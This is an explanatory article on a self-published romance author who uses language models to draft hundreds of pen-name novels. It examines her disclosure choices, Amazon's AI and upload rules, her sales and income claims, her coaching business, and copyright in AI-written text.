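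The writers worked quickly, though. They earned a dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days, or about five minutes per story assuming eight-hour days. Unless the stories were very short, they must have skimmed. A careful reader would do better, but a proofreader with four novels a week may also be tempted to skim. The result supports Hart's decision to have AI check for changed eye colours and leave tone and phrasing to a person.

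### Chatbot replies left in published novels

Several authors have published AI-assisted books with obvious traces of the editing in them. In May 2025, readers of *Darkhollow Academy: Year 2*, a fantasy romance by Lena McDonald, found a chatbot's reply in a scene between the heroine and a dragon prince. It began "I've rewritten the passage to align more with J. Bree's style", according to 404 Media's *Authors Are Accidentally Leaving AI Prompts In their Novels*. J. Bree is another romance author, whose style McDonald had apparently asked the chatbot to imitate.

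IBTimes UK's *AI Prompts Left in Print?* names two other romance authors, K.C. Crowne and Rania Faris, whose books contained similar text. Readers had found the text in Crowne's mafia romance in January, according to ITC.ua. It offered "an enhanced version of your passage" that would make the character Elena more relatable.

The passages quoted in news reports are the models' replies, although the reports usually call them prompts. A chatbot often introduces a rewritten passage with a sentence about what it has changed, and an author who copies the whole answer into the manuscript copies that sentence too. An automated system can make the same mistake unless the model is told to return only the story text or the program removes everything else. A search for phrases such as "enhanced version" would catch many cases in seconds.

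These are also among the easiest errors for a person to spot. A reader might miss a character's eyes changing from grey to brown, but would hardly miss an editorial note in the middle of a love scene. Probably nobody read those chapters after the last AI rewrite. Hart's method guards against this by having a person proofread the book last, provided the proofreader reads every page and doesn't use a chatbot for the final rewriting.

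Self-published authors can also correct such mistakes after publication by uploading a new file. 404 Media bought a copy of McDonald's book and found that the sentence about J. Bree was gone, according to ITC.ua, although screenshots of it survived in reviews on Amazon and Goodreads. No news report has linked a leftover AI reply to Hart, but most of her pen names are secret, and readers who found a reply in a book under one of those names could not connect it to her.

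## Publishing under pen names and deciding whether to disclose AI

To put a book on sale, Hart must fill out KDP's upload form. The first page has a field for the author's name, which can be a pen name, and the second has a question about AI.

According to Self Pub Hub's *KDP AI Rules 2026*, a commercial guide for self-published authors, the AI disclosure question usually comes just before the manuscript upload and covers text, images and translations. An author who answers yes must then specify which of these AI created.

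### What authors have to tell Amazon

Amazon KDP's *Content Guidelines* require authors to report AI-generated content but not AI-assisted content. Text is AI-generated if an AI tool wrote it, "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards". It is AI-assisted if the author wrote it and used AI to edit or check it, or to come up with ideas.

Hart's books count as AI-generated under this rule because language models write her drafts, however much the drafts are revised. A novelist who wrote every chapter from a plot invented by Claude would have nothing to report. An author who used an AI image on the cover would have to report it, even if they wrote every word of the book themselves.

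The guidelines don't cover whether to tell buyers that AI was used. Peter Krass, in *AI-Assisted Writing*, an article for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, writes that typically neither Amazon nor the author tells them. He gives the example of Bill Johns, who has put 445 books on Amazon, all written by ChatGPT. One reviewer complained that Amazon sold such books "without at least informing its customers".

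Amazon says it enforces its guidelines with software and human reviewers, but it relies on authors to answer the AI question truthfully. Buyers never see the answer, so they can't report a false one. Experience in traditional publishing suggests that many authors don't disclose their use of AI even when they have agreed to. Molly Gage, a nonfiction editor, wrote to Jane Friedman, a journalist who covers the book business, about nine authors she had worked with over nine months. Their contracts required them to disclose their use of language models, and none did so at first. Five admitted it when asked directly. Nine authors is a small group, and Gage may remember the troublesome ones best, but a KDP author has no editor who might ask.

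Amazon's KDP rule on AI has not changed in three years. Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026) compared 94 archived copies of the guidelines with the live page, after the trade newsletter IndieAuthor Weekly wrote that Amazon had tightened its AI rules during 2026. The AI section was the same in every copy, back to 20 September 2023. In 2026 Amazon did change the number of books an author may upload.

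### The limit on new titles

In September 2023, Amazon cut the number of new titles an author could create to three a day. Publishers Weekly reported that the company had not seen a spike in publishing but wanted to guard against abuse. At three a day, Hart could have uploaded all 371 books in 124 days. The limit later fell to 10 a week. Krass gives that number as both the maximum and Johns's weekly target. At that rate, Hart could still have uploaded them all in about 37 weeks.

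On 24 September 2026, *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit* (Holloway, 2026) reported that Amazon had reduced its KDP upload limit to two titles per format per week to combat a flood of AI-generated books. Hart has averaged a little over four books a week. At two a week, 371 books would take 186 weeks, or more than three and a half years.

The e-book and paperback of the same novel count toward separate limits because they are different formats. An author could in principle release four different books a week, two only as e-books and two only as paperbacks. This would make little financial sense in romance, because the paperback-only titles would earn nothing from Kindle Unlimited. Using more pen names doesn't raise the limit, because Amazon allows each person only one KDP account.

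Hart may have an exemption. Amazon mentions the limit at the bottom of a KDP help page, *What file formats are supported for eBook manuscripts?*, without giving a number, and invites anyone who expects to create many titles regularly to ask for an exception. If she doesn't have one, her production on Amazon has roughly halved since the change. That slowdown could also explain why the Guardian's total in mid-November was no higher than AFP's in October. At two books a week, she would have added only about six in those three weeks, few enough for a reporter to keep using the old figure.

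### Rules on other platforms

IngramSpark, a self-publishing service whose parent company supplies bookshops and libraries, has been stricter than Amazon. Under its 2020 catalogue guidelines, it could remove books created with AI or automated processes. Like Amazon's question, such a rule works only if authors admit to using AI or somebody notices.

Amazon does not show readers whether an author has disclosed using AI, but MyBibliotheca, a much smaller site, does. Its *Disclosing AI on ARC and The Commons* (2026) announced in November that authors who list books or advance copies on the site must tick a box if they used AI, then choose how they used it from a list that includes writing, editing, outlining, translation and cover art. Readers see an "AI disclosed" mark on the cover and can open the list of uses, which comes with a warning that nobody has verified it.

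This system covers more than Amazon's, which exempts editing and outlining. It puts the same mark on a novel that Claude wrote and one that Claude proofread, so a reader has to open the list to learn the difference. MyBibliotheca has little to lose from this policy because it doesn't sell books, whereas Amazon would be marking products it earns money from.

### What pen names are for

Readers follow an author's name because they expect more of what they liked. Someone who finishes one of Hart's sweet teenage romances should not find a mafia kidnapping in the next. A separate pen name for each kind of story lets readers know what to expect. Readers can also follow a writer through Amazon's author pages, and someone who follows one of Hart's names need not hear about the books under the others. But each new name starts with no followers or reviews.

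Pen names also conceal how much one person publishes. Spread evenly over the 21 pen names in Alter's account, Hart's 215 or so books a year come to around 10 per name, close to what she used to write without AI. Someone who looked up one of these names would see what looks like a hard-working romance novelist. AFP said only that she had "more than 10" names. With 11, each would publish about 20 books a year, which is fast but not unheard of in self-published romance. Hart probably doesn't spread her books evenly, so some names may have many more than others.

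Authors used pen names to hide how much they wrote long before AI. Stephen King published several novels as Richard Bachman, partly because publishers then believed readers would not buy more than one book a year from the same writer. Hart's pen names matter to the argument about disclosure because readers who find out about them also learn that a language model wrote the drafts.

Using separate pen names also limits the damage from a badly received book. The minimally edited books that Hart published as an experiment may have collected bad reviews, but those reviews affect only the pen name she used for them. If readers claim that books under one pen name were written with AI, they have no way to connect that name with the other 20.

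### Hart's policy and the abuse she reports

Hart mentions AI only when a sales platform requires it, according to AFP's interview in The Straits Times. Amazon requires authors to disclose AI use only to the company, so she can follow its rules without readers learning how she wrote a book. Only she and Amazon know whether she discloses this truthfully. Entangled Text reports that she advises other authors who use AI to keep quiet about it too.

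Her reason in February was commercial. She told Alter that "there's still a strong stigma around the technology", as quoted by Gizmodo. After Alter's article, Hart and her family faced bullying, threats and doxing (the publication of their private information), according to PublishDrive. By October she had received "tens of thousands" of hate messages and several death threats, she told AFP. These numbers are her own, but AFP found many social media posts calling her a "grifter" or a "villain".

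The abuse is a good reason for Hart to hide her legal name, but a weaker reason to hide her use of AI, because an AI notice on a book published under a pen name doesn't reveal who or where she is. A notice might make hostile readers try harder to identify her, but the main risk is lower sales.

Other writers also choose not to disclose their use of AI. The Decoder, citing Alter's article, reports that the book promotion service BookBub surveyed more than 1,200 authors. About a third used generative AI for plotting, outlining or writing, and most of those did not tell their readers. According to the same article, even authors who publicly oppose AI have secretly signed up for Hart's classes.

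The survey counts someone who asks ChatGPT for plot ideas as an AI user, and Amazon doesn't require that person to report anything. The results therefore don't show that hundreds of authors are passing off generated novels as their own. BookBub also surveyed its own partners rather than a random sample. Holloway reports in *BookBub Survey Finds Indie Authors Divided on AI Use* that 69 percent of respondents only self-publish. Authors with publishers may behave differently because they have more to lose. The German publisher Rowohlt cancelled its edition of a novel by Thélyson Orélien over undisclosed AI use, but only the platforms that sell Hart's books can cancel them in that way.

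### Authors who do tell readers

Future Fiction Press publishes only AI-generated novels and puts a notice on each book's Amazon page. This shows that authors can already tell Amazon buyers about AI by writing it in the description. The company's co-founder, Elizabeth Ann West, told Alter, "If you hide that there's A.I., it sells just fine," according to The Decoder. West has a stake in the subject, but her remark is more credible than praise for labels would be, because it goes against her company's policy. Sales figures for labelled and unlabelled books would make it more useful.

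Some authors advertise their use of AI. Tuuli Hongisto's *Advertising with AI* (2025) examines books on Amazon that present ChatGPT as a co-author. Crediting ChatGPT can attract people who are curious about what a machine writes, but a romance reader who wants to be absorbed in a love story is less likely to see it as a selling point.

### How a label changes readers' opinions

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) summarises several experiments that measure the effect of a label by showing people the same work with different information about who made it. In one, participants rated the same news articles more favourably when told that a person, rather than a computer, had written them. Without labels, the computer's articles had scored higher for credibility. In another, 565 participants rated identical paintings lower for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when they were labelled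 as AI-generated.

A third group of researchers ran 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants, registering their plans in advance so they could not adjust the analysis to suit the results. Participants trusted people less when those people disclosed that they had used AI. Disclosure reduced trust even among participants who already suspected AI use, so it did harm beyond confirming a suspicion.

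The closest test to fiction comes from Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin's *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025). They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial incident in dozens of styles, and had GPT-4 write its own versions. The 556 participants compared passages with no labels, with correct labels or with the labels swapped. They were 13.7 percentage points more likely to choose a passage when it was labelled as human than when it was labelled as AI, regardless of which had written it, a small effect by statistical standards.

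A shift of that size could still hurt a book's sales, but none of these experiments measured sales. Participants judged short pieces that a researcher gave them, whereas Kindle Unlimited readers choose from hundreds of covers and may never reach a notice at the end of the description. Those who do may skip the book altogether, which would hurt the author more than a slightly lower rating. Hart is unusually well placed to test this, because she could add a notice to every second book under one pen name and compare the pages read.

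### Whether buyers are entitled to know

The simplest argument for telling buyers about AI use is that many of them want to know. In a YouGov poll, 56 percent of Americans said they would want to know before starting a book whether its author had used AI, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *Readers Want AI Disclosure, Says YouGov Poll Conducted with Black Château Enterprises*. Many also said they would feel less fulfilled if they found out afterwards. Black Château is a book-marketing firm, and people readily say yes to more information in a survey, but the result still suggests that many readers care.

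Hart answers that in all her years as a writer nobody had asked about her creative process. That is probably true, but readers had little reason to ask, because until recently they could correctly assume that a person had written the sentences in a novel.

Hart makes a stronger point about Orélien's book, which critics had praised before the accusations. She asked AFP whether people who hate a book only after learning that AI wrote it hate the book or the AI. The label experiments partly support her, because people rate identical work lower when they believe a machine made it. Hart treats this as prejudice, and labels might do more harm than good if they feed it.

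People often care where a thing comes from even when they can't detect any difference. A diner who avoids meat for moral reasons would object to beef stock in a vegetable soup, however good it tasted. Some readers similarly object to AI because of how companies trained the models or because they want to support working writers. Others want to feel that a person meant what they are reading. A blind test can't show that any of these readers are mistaken. Authors would also have no reason to hide their use of AI if disclosing it made no difference to buyers.

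Hart also told AFP that readers return books they think are rubbish. Refunds protect buyers against a dull or badly edited novel, but readers who object to AI can't ask for a refund on those grounds unless they know the author used it.

When some authors don't disclose that they use AI, it also affects those who don't use it, because readers who can't check start to guess. Dibia analysed 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 nonfiction Amazon bestsellers and found that in 4.4 percent of them, the reviewer suspected AI had written the book. The share was 35 percent for books about generative AI, and even for gardening books it was 5.7 percent. Some reviewers had solid evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist, but others used "AI-generated" as an insult for bland writing. One reader told Friedman about an author whose editor wanted metaphors and similes removed because they might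 look like signs of AI.

### The comparison with ghostwriters

A ghostwriter writes a book that appears under someone else's name, usually without any notice to readers. Several people who responded to Friedman's writing on AI compared using AI to hiring a ghostwriter. They asked why an author should have to mention Claude if publishers may sell a celebrity's novel without mentioning the professional who wrote it. Hart has worked as a ghostwriter herself.

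In one respect, ghostwriting misleads readers more than Hart does. People buy a celebrity's novel because of the celebrity, who may have contributed little beyond a name and a few conversations. Hart's pen names belong to nobody famous, so her readers haven't paid extra for a connection with a particular person.

Readers of a ghostwritten novel can still assume that a human wrote it. One of Friedman's commenters objected to comparing AI with ghostwriting for this reason, since ghostwriters, editors and research assistants are all people. The two cases also differ for readers who care about consent and pay, because a ghostwriter agrees to go without credit and receives a fee.

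The comparison is more convincing when AI helps with a draft than when it writes the whole thing. Few novels list everyone who suggested a plot twist or tightened a chapter, so it would be odd to demand a notice when an author asks ChatGPT for the same help. But Hart's method may most resemble that of the American thriller writer James Patterson, who gives human co-authors detailed outlines, has them write the drafts, and prints their names on the covers.

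One could also accept the comparison and conclude that ghostwritten books should carry a notice too. Readers have long put up with publishers not mentioning ghostwriters, but that doesn't show that readers had no right to know.

### Labels for books written by people

If authors who use AI won't disclose it, other authors can still label their own books as human-written. The Authors Guild, the main professional body for American writers, offers a "Human Authored" mark. Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026) reports that the union now offers the label to its almost 3,000 members, and that Belgian publishers are considering their own mark. The Canadian label permits AI for assistive tasks such as research and outlining, a distinction much like Amazon's. The novelist who wrote up a plot by Claude might therefore qualify for it, but Hart would not.

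The advantage of this arrangement is that the people who apply the label benefit from it, but dishonest authors can benefit too. Friedman points out that the Guild's certification relies on the honour system. It establishes only that a real person submitted the book and vowed that they had created it. Services that check the text itself, such as Verify My Writing, use AI detectors, which can be wrong, and the writer would probably have to pay the fees.

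According to Entangled Text, Austrian publishers have rejected a general AI-free sticker as unworkable and adopted a model contract that requires disclosure instead. A contract gives a publisher grounds to act if an author lies, although Gage's experience suggests the publisher still needs to ask. Self-published authors sign no such contract, so this solution would not apply to Hart.

### What the law requires

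The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general rule on disclosure, but it doesn't require a notice on a novel. Article 50 requires companies that provide AI systems to mark the output in a form that software can read. It also requires people and businesses that use such systems to disclose AI-generated text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. This second duty would cover a news report about an election but not a romance novel. Even the news report would be exempt if a person had reviewed it and someone took editorial responsibility for it.

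The Act can apply to users outside the EU when people inside it use the output, so Hart's exemption does not come from living in Cape Town. The Act also has rules on realistic fake images and recordings that could apply to some covers and audiobooks, though the rules are lighter for plainly fictional works.

The Act as passed in 2024 set Article 50 to start applying on 2 August 2026. The European Commission later proposed giving the makers of existing systems more time to comply with the marking duty. That duty could eventually affect authors indirectly, because Amazon could compare any marks that survived copying and editing with authors' answers on the upload form, although a thorough rewrite would probably destroy the marks.

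No federal law in the United States requires a notice on AI-generated novels. California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI providers to help people identify AI-generated images, video and audio, but not text. General consumer law prohibits deception, and a regulator would have a much easier case against an author who falsely claimed to have written a book without AI than against one who said nothing. Amazon also forbids descriptions meant to mislead customers. An invented biography describing a pen name's years of writing would be riskier for Hart than leaving AI out of the book's description.

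China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, cover text as well as images and sound, and they require users to declare AI-generated content they post online. The rules have no general exception for fiction, so an author who posted AI-generated chapters on a Chinese web-novel platform would apparently have to label them.

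## Checking the number of books, the sales and the income

The New York Times, AFP and the Guardian have each published figures from their own interviews with Hart. Alexandra Alter's figures for the New York Times appear in the excerpt in *A.I. Use Case*, and AFP's are in its interview, which The Straits Times carried.

| Source | Books | Pen names | Copies | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times, February 2026 | More than 200 in 2025 | 21 | About 50,000 | Six figures |
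| AFP, October 2026 | 371 since February 2025 | More than 10 | More than one million | More than $1 million so far in 2026 |
| Guardian, November 2026 | 370 | 21 | – | "High six figures" |

The two latest income figures may be compatible. The Guardian is a British newspaper, and if its figure was in pounds, "high six figures" could easily be more than a million dollars. Hart may also have given one reporter her income before expenses and the other her income after them.

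Her income for 2025 fits what she had said before the Times interview. In late 2025 she claimed "multiple five-figure months", according to PublishDrive's podcast notes. An income of $100,000 over the eleven months from February averages about $9,000 a month, so one would expect a few months above $10,000.

### What counts as a book

Alter writes that Hart created 21 pen names and published "dozens of novels" in the eight months after February 2025, but also that she produced more than 200 in the year. These claims are hard to reconcile. If "dozens" means fewer than 100, Hart must have published over 100 books in the last three months of 2025, about twice her pace in 2026. More likely, Alter used "dozens" loosely.

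AFP's 371 "titles" may also be fewer than 371 different stories. On Amazon, a German translation of a novel is a separate title, and so is a box set of three novels already on sale. PublishDrive reports that Hart's coaching programme teaches authors to earn extra money from translations and audio, so she probably sells these versions of her own books too. If 250 of the titles were new novels and the rest translations and box sets, she would still have written a new novel every two and a half days.

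Hart's total is unlikely to include other people's books, at least for the first year, because she said on the podcast in late 2025 that her AI pen names "are run just by me" (quoted in Gizmodo). It could still include some, since *South African Author Says She Has Published 370 AI-Assisted Novels* (Whitehead, 2026) describes Hart's company as a training and publishing business, and a publisher might count its clients' books.

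### What one sale or one read pays

Amazon pays KDP authors 70 percent of the price of an e-book that costs between $2.99 and $9.99, less a delivery fee of a few cents for a novel without pictures. Outside that range it pays 35 percent. For a paperback at $9.99 or more, it pays 60 percent of the price, less the cost of printing.

Kindle Unlimited pays authors for each page the first time a subscriber reads it. Amazon converts each book into standard pages so that an author can't earn more by enlarging the type. It announces the size of the monthly pool that funds these payments, and authors work out the rate per page from their own statements. In 2025 the American rate was between 0.4 and 0.5 cents. The table uses a rate of 0.45 cents and an assumed length of about 270 standard pages for a 50,000-word romance.

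| What the reader does | What the author earns |
|---|---|
| Buys the e-book at $0.99 | $0.35 |
| Buys the e-book at $2.99 | About $2.05 |
| Buys the e-book at $4.99 | About $3.45 |
| Buys a 200-page paperback at $12.99 | About $4.40 |
| Borrows the book and reads all of it | About $1.22 |
| Borrows the book and stops after 50 pages | About $0.23 |

Hart's titles are unknown, so her prices are too, but self-published romances commonly cost between $2.99 and $4.99. At those prices, 50,000 e-book sales would earn her between $102,500 and $172,500. Her numbers for 2025 are therefore believable, and her income was probably in the low six figures unless she also earned a lot from Kindle Unlimited.

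Sales per book are modest. In Aftermath, Gita Jackson calculated that 50,000 copies across 200 books is an average of 250 each, and argued that the business works only for someone who doesn't care whether the books are good. At $2 a copy, each book brought in about $500 on average. A novelist who spent six months on a book could not live on that, but Hart can if she publishes four a week and the text of each costs her less than $80.

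### From 50,000 copies to a million

AFP's numbers are much harder to accept at first sight. A million copies across 371 titles is about 2,700 per title, nearly eleven times the average for 2025.

It isn't clear that the million refers only to these books. AFP wrote that Hart "has sold more than one million books, by her own estimate", without giving a starting date. Николаев gives February 2025 as the start, citing the Russian news agency TASS, which cited the radio station EWN. Someone along that chain could easily have taken the date from the sentence about the 371 titles.

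If the date is right, Hart sold 50,000 copies in 2025 and about 950,000 between January and 23 October 2026. That is about 3,200 a day, compared with 150 a day the year before. She had more books on sale in 2026, about 285 on average compared with about 100 in 2025 (assuming she added them at a steady rate), but each would still have had to sell seven or eight times as fast.

Hart's income did not keep up with the number of copies sold. A million dollars from 950,000 copies is about $1.05 a copy, while in 2025 she made at least $2 a copy. Any explanation of the figures has to account for both the extra copies and the lower earnings per copy.

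**Earlier books.** Some of the 90 books that Hart says she wrote without AI were published by Harlequin and Mills & Boon, which sell far more copies than most self-published authors do. If she made her million dollars in 2026 at $2.05 a copy, she sold about 490,000 copies that year. Subtracting those and the 50,000 from 2025 from a total of one million leaves about 460,000 for the older books, or about 5,100 each over her whole career, which is quite possible. The price per copy would then make sense, but the AI books would still have had to sell almost four times as fast in 2026 as in 2025.

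**Free and cheap copies.** Romance authors often give away the first book of a series to draw readers into the rest. The average would come out about right if half of the 950,000 copies were free, or if three in five sold at 99 cents, and the others earned $2.05. Either policy would also help explain the faster sales, since people download free books readily.

"More than one million" is a round figure for both the copies and the dollars. If Hart had earned $1.4 million from 950,000 copies, the average would be $1.47 per copy. She may also have included her coaching income, although AFP's sentence links the money to the books.

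Authors often count a complete read of a book borrowed through Kindle Unlimited as a sale, but Amazon's sales reports list purchases and pages read separately. Hart may have given Alter only the number of purchases and given AFP the total of purchases and complete reads.

This last explanation fits the figures surprisingly well. Suppose that readers bought all 50,000 copies in 2025 at $2.99, and that subscribers also read the equivalent of 240,000 complete books. Her income for 2025 would have been about $395,000, which is still six figures. She had more titles on sale in 2026, but the period was shorter. If each title sold and was read at the same rate, her totals for 2026 would be about two and a half times those for 2025, or a million dollars and some 730,000 sales and reads. With the 290,000 from 2025, that makes 1.02 million sales and reads.

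The number of reads in this example is a guess, chosen to bring the income to a million dollars. The number of copies also comes to a million, which that choice did not guarantee. So Hart's figures could all be roughly true without a leap in how well her books sell.

For the Kindle Unlimited explanation to hold, about three quarters of Hart's 2025 income would have to come from the subscription, which is high but believable in romance. Her older books would also have to keep earning as much as new ones, though most books sell best in their first weeks. Neither Alter nor AFP mentions whether her books are in the subscription at all. Still, this explanation requires fewer coincidences than the others, and Hart could confirm it by giving separate figures for purchases and pages read.

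One of her novels also reached Amazon's top 100 bestsellers, according to AFP. This could mean the top 100 for the whole Kindle store, which takes perhaps a thousand sales and borrows a day, or the top 100 for one of Amazon's many narrow categories, where a handful of sales a day is enough if the category is quiet. Alter wrote in February that none of the books had been a huge blockbuster, so if the novel made the main list, it probably did so later. Even a thousand copies a day for a month would be only 30,000, a small part of the million.

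### Whether Amazon favours monthly releases

Hart claims Amazon's ranking favours authors who release a book at least once a month. If she is right, her large output helps each book sell.

Amazon has never published its ranking formula. It tells authors that a book's sales rank depends on recent and past activity, including Kindle Unlimited borrows, and is relative to other books. It doesn't mention how often the author publishes, so by this account a novelist who publishes one book a year and another who publishes twelve should get the same rank for the same pattern of sales.

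Frequent releases can help sales even without such a rule. For roughly its first 30 days, a new e-book can appear on Amazon's lists of new releases, where it competes with far fewer books. Amazon also announces new books to the author's followers. Self-published authors call the drop in sales when this attention ends the "30-day cliff". An author who publishes every month always has a book that is still getting this attention, and readers who find it may then read the older ones.

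To an author watching her sales, this would look much the same as a ranking bonus. The difference matters to a writer deciding whether to speed up, because the benefit of a new release depends on people wanting the book. Comparing fast authors with slow ones wouldn't separate the two explanations either, since fast authors have more books for readers to find. Hart could test this properly by randomly assigning half of a group of similar pen names to monthly releases and the rest to quarterly ones, then comparing earnings per book.

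Her claim helps explain how many books she publishes. One book a month under each of 21 pen names would be 252 a year, and she publishes about 215. She reached that pace before September 2026, when Amazon cut its limit to two new titles per format per week, according to Holloway. Unless she has an exemption, the new limit allows her at most 104 e-books a year, enough for monthly releases under only eight names.

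On the podcast, Hart also described her pen names as an experiment to see if she could "substitute volume of publishing as opposed to throwing ad money into something", and said that so far she could, Gizmodo reports. Many self-published authors spend a large part of their royalties on advertisements, so if Hart spends nothing on them, she keeps more of her earnings than an author with the same sales usually does.

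### What anyone has checked

None of the articles mentions a reporter seeing sales records. AFP calls the million copies Hart's estimate. Alter states the 50,000 copies and six-figure earnings as fact, but adds "she said" when reporting that Hart has taught 1,600 people. Reporters usually attribute what they haven't confirmed, so the contrast is a small reason to think Alter saw some evidence for the sales. Jackson complains that the Times made "very little effort to confirm independently" what Hart told it, but Jackson can't know what Alter asked to see.

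Later articles differ in how they present the count of 200 novels. Landymore, in *"Novelist" Boasts That Using AI She Can Churn Out a New Book*, attributes it to Hart with "Hart says", while Newser repeats it as fact. Neither had new information, so their agreement with the Times is not further evidence for the count.

Anyone with a list of the pen names could do much of the checking in an afternoon. Amazon shows a publication date for every book, so they could count the titles, leaving out translations and box sets. It also shows each book's current sales rank, which commercial services convert into rough estimates of daily sales. The estimate for a single book can be far off, but the total for 371 books would easily be accurate enough to distinguish sales of 150 copies a day from sales of 3,200.

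Checking Hart's income requires documents from her. Her KDP account shows royalties by month, and Amazon sends authors outside the United States an annual American tax form covering their US royalties. The form for 2025 should have reached her by spring 2026, so a reporter could already ask for it, but the form for 2026 won't exist until next year. Amazon pays royalties about 60 days after the end of each month, so by 23 October Hart had received money only for sales up to July. Her million dollars must therefore either include royalties not yet paid or leave out almost three months of sales.

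She could show a reporter these records in confidence, as she presumably did with her legal name, and keep her pen names secret from everyone else. She might also let outsiders see part of the business. In February she told Alter that she was adding three pen names that would be openly AI-assisted. If she disclosed those names, outsiders could easily count the books and follow their ranks. By October she was telling AFP that she mentions AI only when a platform requires it, so she may have dropped the plan.

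### Plot Prose and Authorythm

Hart earns money from other writers as well as from readers. When Gizmodo looked at the website of her coaching company, Plot Prose, it was selling a $300 mentorship called the February Launchpad. The company promised to take a customer from one idea to "a fully published author with a three-book catalogue". It also offered a separate package for customers who wanted to skip the drafting, with a novel that was 90 percent complete and ready for publication.

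Landymore reports that much of Hart's teaching is about getting chatbots to write explicit scenes. Hart also recommends giving the model an "ick list" of words it would otherwise overuse, and says to "be shameless" when describing sexual tastes to a machine.

Plot Prose's income is unclear because Alter puts its number of students at more than 1,600 and AFP at several hundred. At $300 each, 1,600 students would have paid $480,000, possibly more than Hart's books earned in 2025, while 300 students would have paid $90,000. Many probably paid less for a single class, and some will have paid more, so either total could be far too high or too low.

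The software could become the larger business. In February, Alter wrote that Hart was rolling out a program that could generate a book from an outline in under an hour, for $80 to $250 a month. This was probably an early version of Authorythm, which Pajonas and Favorite introduced on their podcast in April as an "operating system for authors". Besides drafting a series, it is supposed to keep an author's business data and marketing in one place. Hart and her lead programmer, Phil, also promised that it would relieve the "editing stew" of anxiety that delays authors. It had not launched by October.

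A thousand subscribers at the lowest price would pay a total of $960,000 a year, about what Hart claims to earn from her books. She could earn that without finding readers for a new novel every other day.

A customer would have to sell 39 copies a month at $2.99 to cover the cheapest subscription, or 122 to cover the most expensive. Someone who published one book a month and matched Hart's 2025 average of 250 copies per book would cover either. But Hart had 14 years' experience in publishing, and a beginner should expect to sell fewer. Whether the software is worth buying depends heavily on whether her sales figures are true and other people can match them.

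### The conflict of interest

The critics' main objection is that Hart profits when other writers believe AI novels have made her rich, and she is also the source for that claim. Jackson compares her with people who sell courses on becoming a YouTube star, citing a video by John Walsh, who took several of these courses. One teacher selling hours of lectures on success had only 4,000 subscribers. Walsh could check this because YouTube displays the number, but a writer thinking of paying Hart $300 has no equivalent figure to look up.

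The romance novelist Ella Dawson, a friend of Jackson's, put it more bluntly and told her that the Times reporter "got snowed".

Hart's financial interest is a good reason to ask for records, but it doesn't make her figures false. Someone who had found a profitable way to write novels might well teach it too. A person inventing sales to attract students would also be unlikely to choose her February figure of 250 copies a book, which Jackson could immediately use against her. The October figures of a million copies and a million dollars deserve more suspicion, because they are better suited to selling software and came out just as she was preparing to launch some, though borrowed books could account for them.

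Hart answered critics who call her work slop by telling AFP, "Books are selling." That may be a fair reply to someone who thinks nobody wants her novels, but it can't resolve doubts about the sales themselves. She has also said that she agreed to speak publicly because somebody needed to start the conversation about AI. This is probably partly true, since the attention has brought her death threats as well as customers.

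Hart has been accused of selling an easy route to riches, though her podcast interviews are more cautious than her company's advertising. According to PublishDrive, she tells the people she mentors that there is no magic shortcut and that they still have to learn story craft, edit well, build a newsletter and plan their releases. Her company, Plot Prose, was offering to have three books on sale for a beginner by the end of a $300 programme. Both messages can be honest, because publishing three books is much easier than earning a living from them. The best evidence for her method would be her students' earnings, particularly those of students who had never published before they met her.

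## Who owns a book written with AI

Copyright lets authors stop others from copying and selling their work, even under another name, and they get it automatically when they write something original. In the United States, Hart probably holds the copyright to only a small part of each novel. In South Africa, where she lives, she may hold it for the whole text, although no court there has ruled on a case like hers.

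### The American rule on human authors

The US Copyright Act protects "original works of authorship", and courts have always taken an author to be a human being. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, challenged this by applying to register a picture made by his program, the Creativity Machine. According to Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, But One Thing Is Cert-ain*, he named the program as the only author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused to register the picture, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The court pointed out that some of the Act's rules make sense only if authors are people. For example, copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and an author's widow or children can inherit certain rights.

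On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal and gave no reasons, Bomboy reported in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026). The refusal ended his case but was not a ruling on the law. The Court could still take up human authorship in a later case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026).

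Thaler had told the Office that a machine made the picture on its own. Hart would name herself as the author, so her claim would depend on how much of the novel she wrote.

### Why prompts don't make an author

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concludes that prompts alone don't give a user enough control over the result to hold copyright in it. Copyright covers the expression of an idea, not the idea itself, and the Office regards a prompt as ideas that the model expresses. The Office tested this with a detailed request for a picture of a cat. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the image followed the request, but the model determined the cat's breed, colouring and pose and added a stray human hand.

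Anyone can run a similar test on a novel by giving a model the same chapter outline twice. The two chapters will have the same events, which come from the author's outline, but few sentences in common, because the model generates the wording.

People can still own parts of a work they make with AI. If they give the model something they wrote and it remains recognisable in the output, they keep their copyright in that writing. They can also gain rights by rewriting the output substantially or by selecting and arranging pieces of it creatively.

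The main test of whether very detailed prompting can secure copyright is a lawsuit by Jason Allen, whose picture won the digital art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. He entered at least 624 prompts into the image generator Midjourney before he got a version he liked, which he then retouched. The U.S. Copyright Office offered to register his own changes if he excluded what Midjourney had made, but he insisted on registering the whole picture. The Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) compares him to a collector who commissions a painting and turns down several attempts before accepting one. The artist still painted the picture, even though the collector may have worked hard at giving directions.

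According to the filing, the case does not concern newer models that let people edit an image step by step, and nothing showed that Allen's first 623 prompts affected the 624th. Hart could argue that she has more control than Allen had, because when she has a model revise a chapter, the new version builds on the old one. The court had not decided the case as of July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026), and no ruling appears to have followed.

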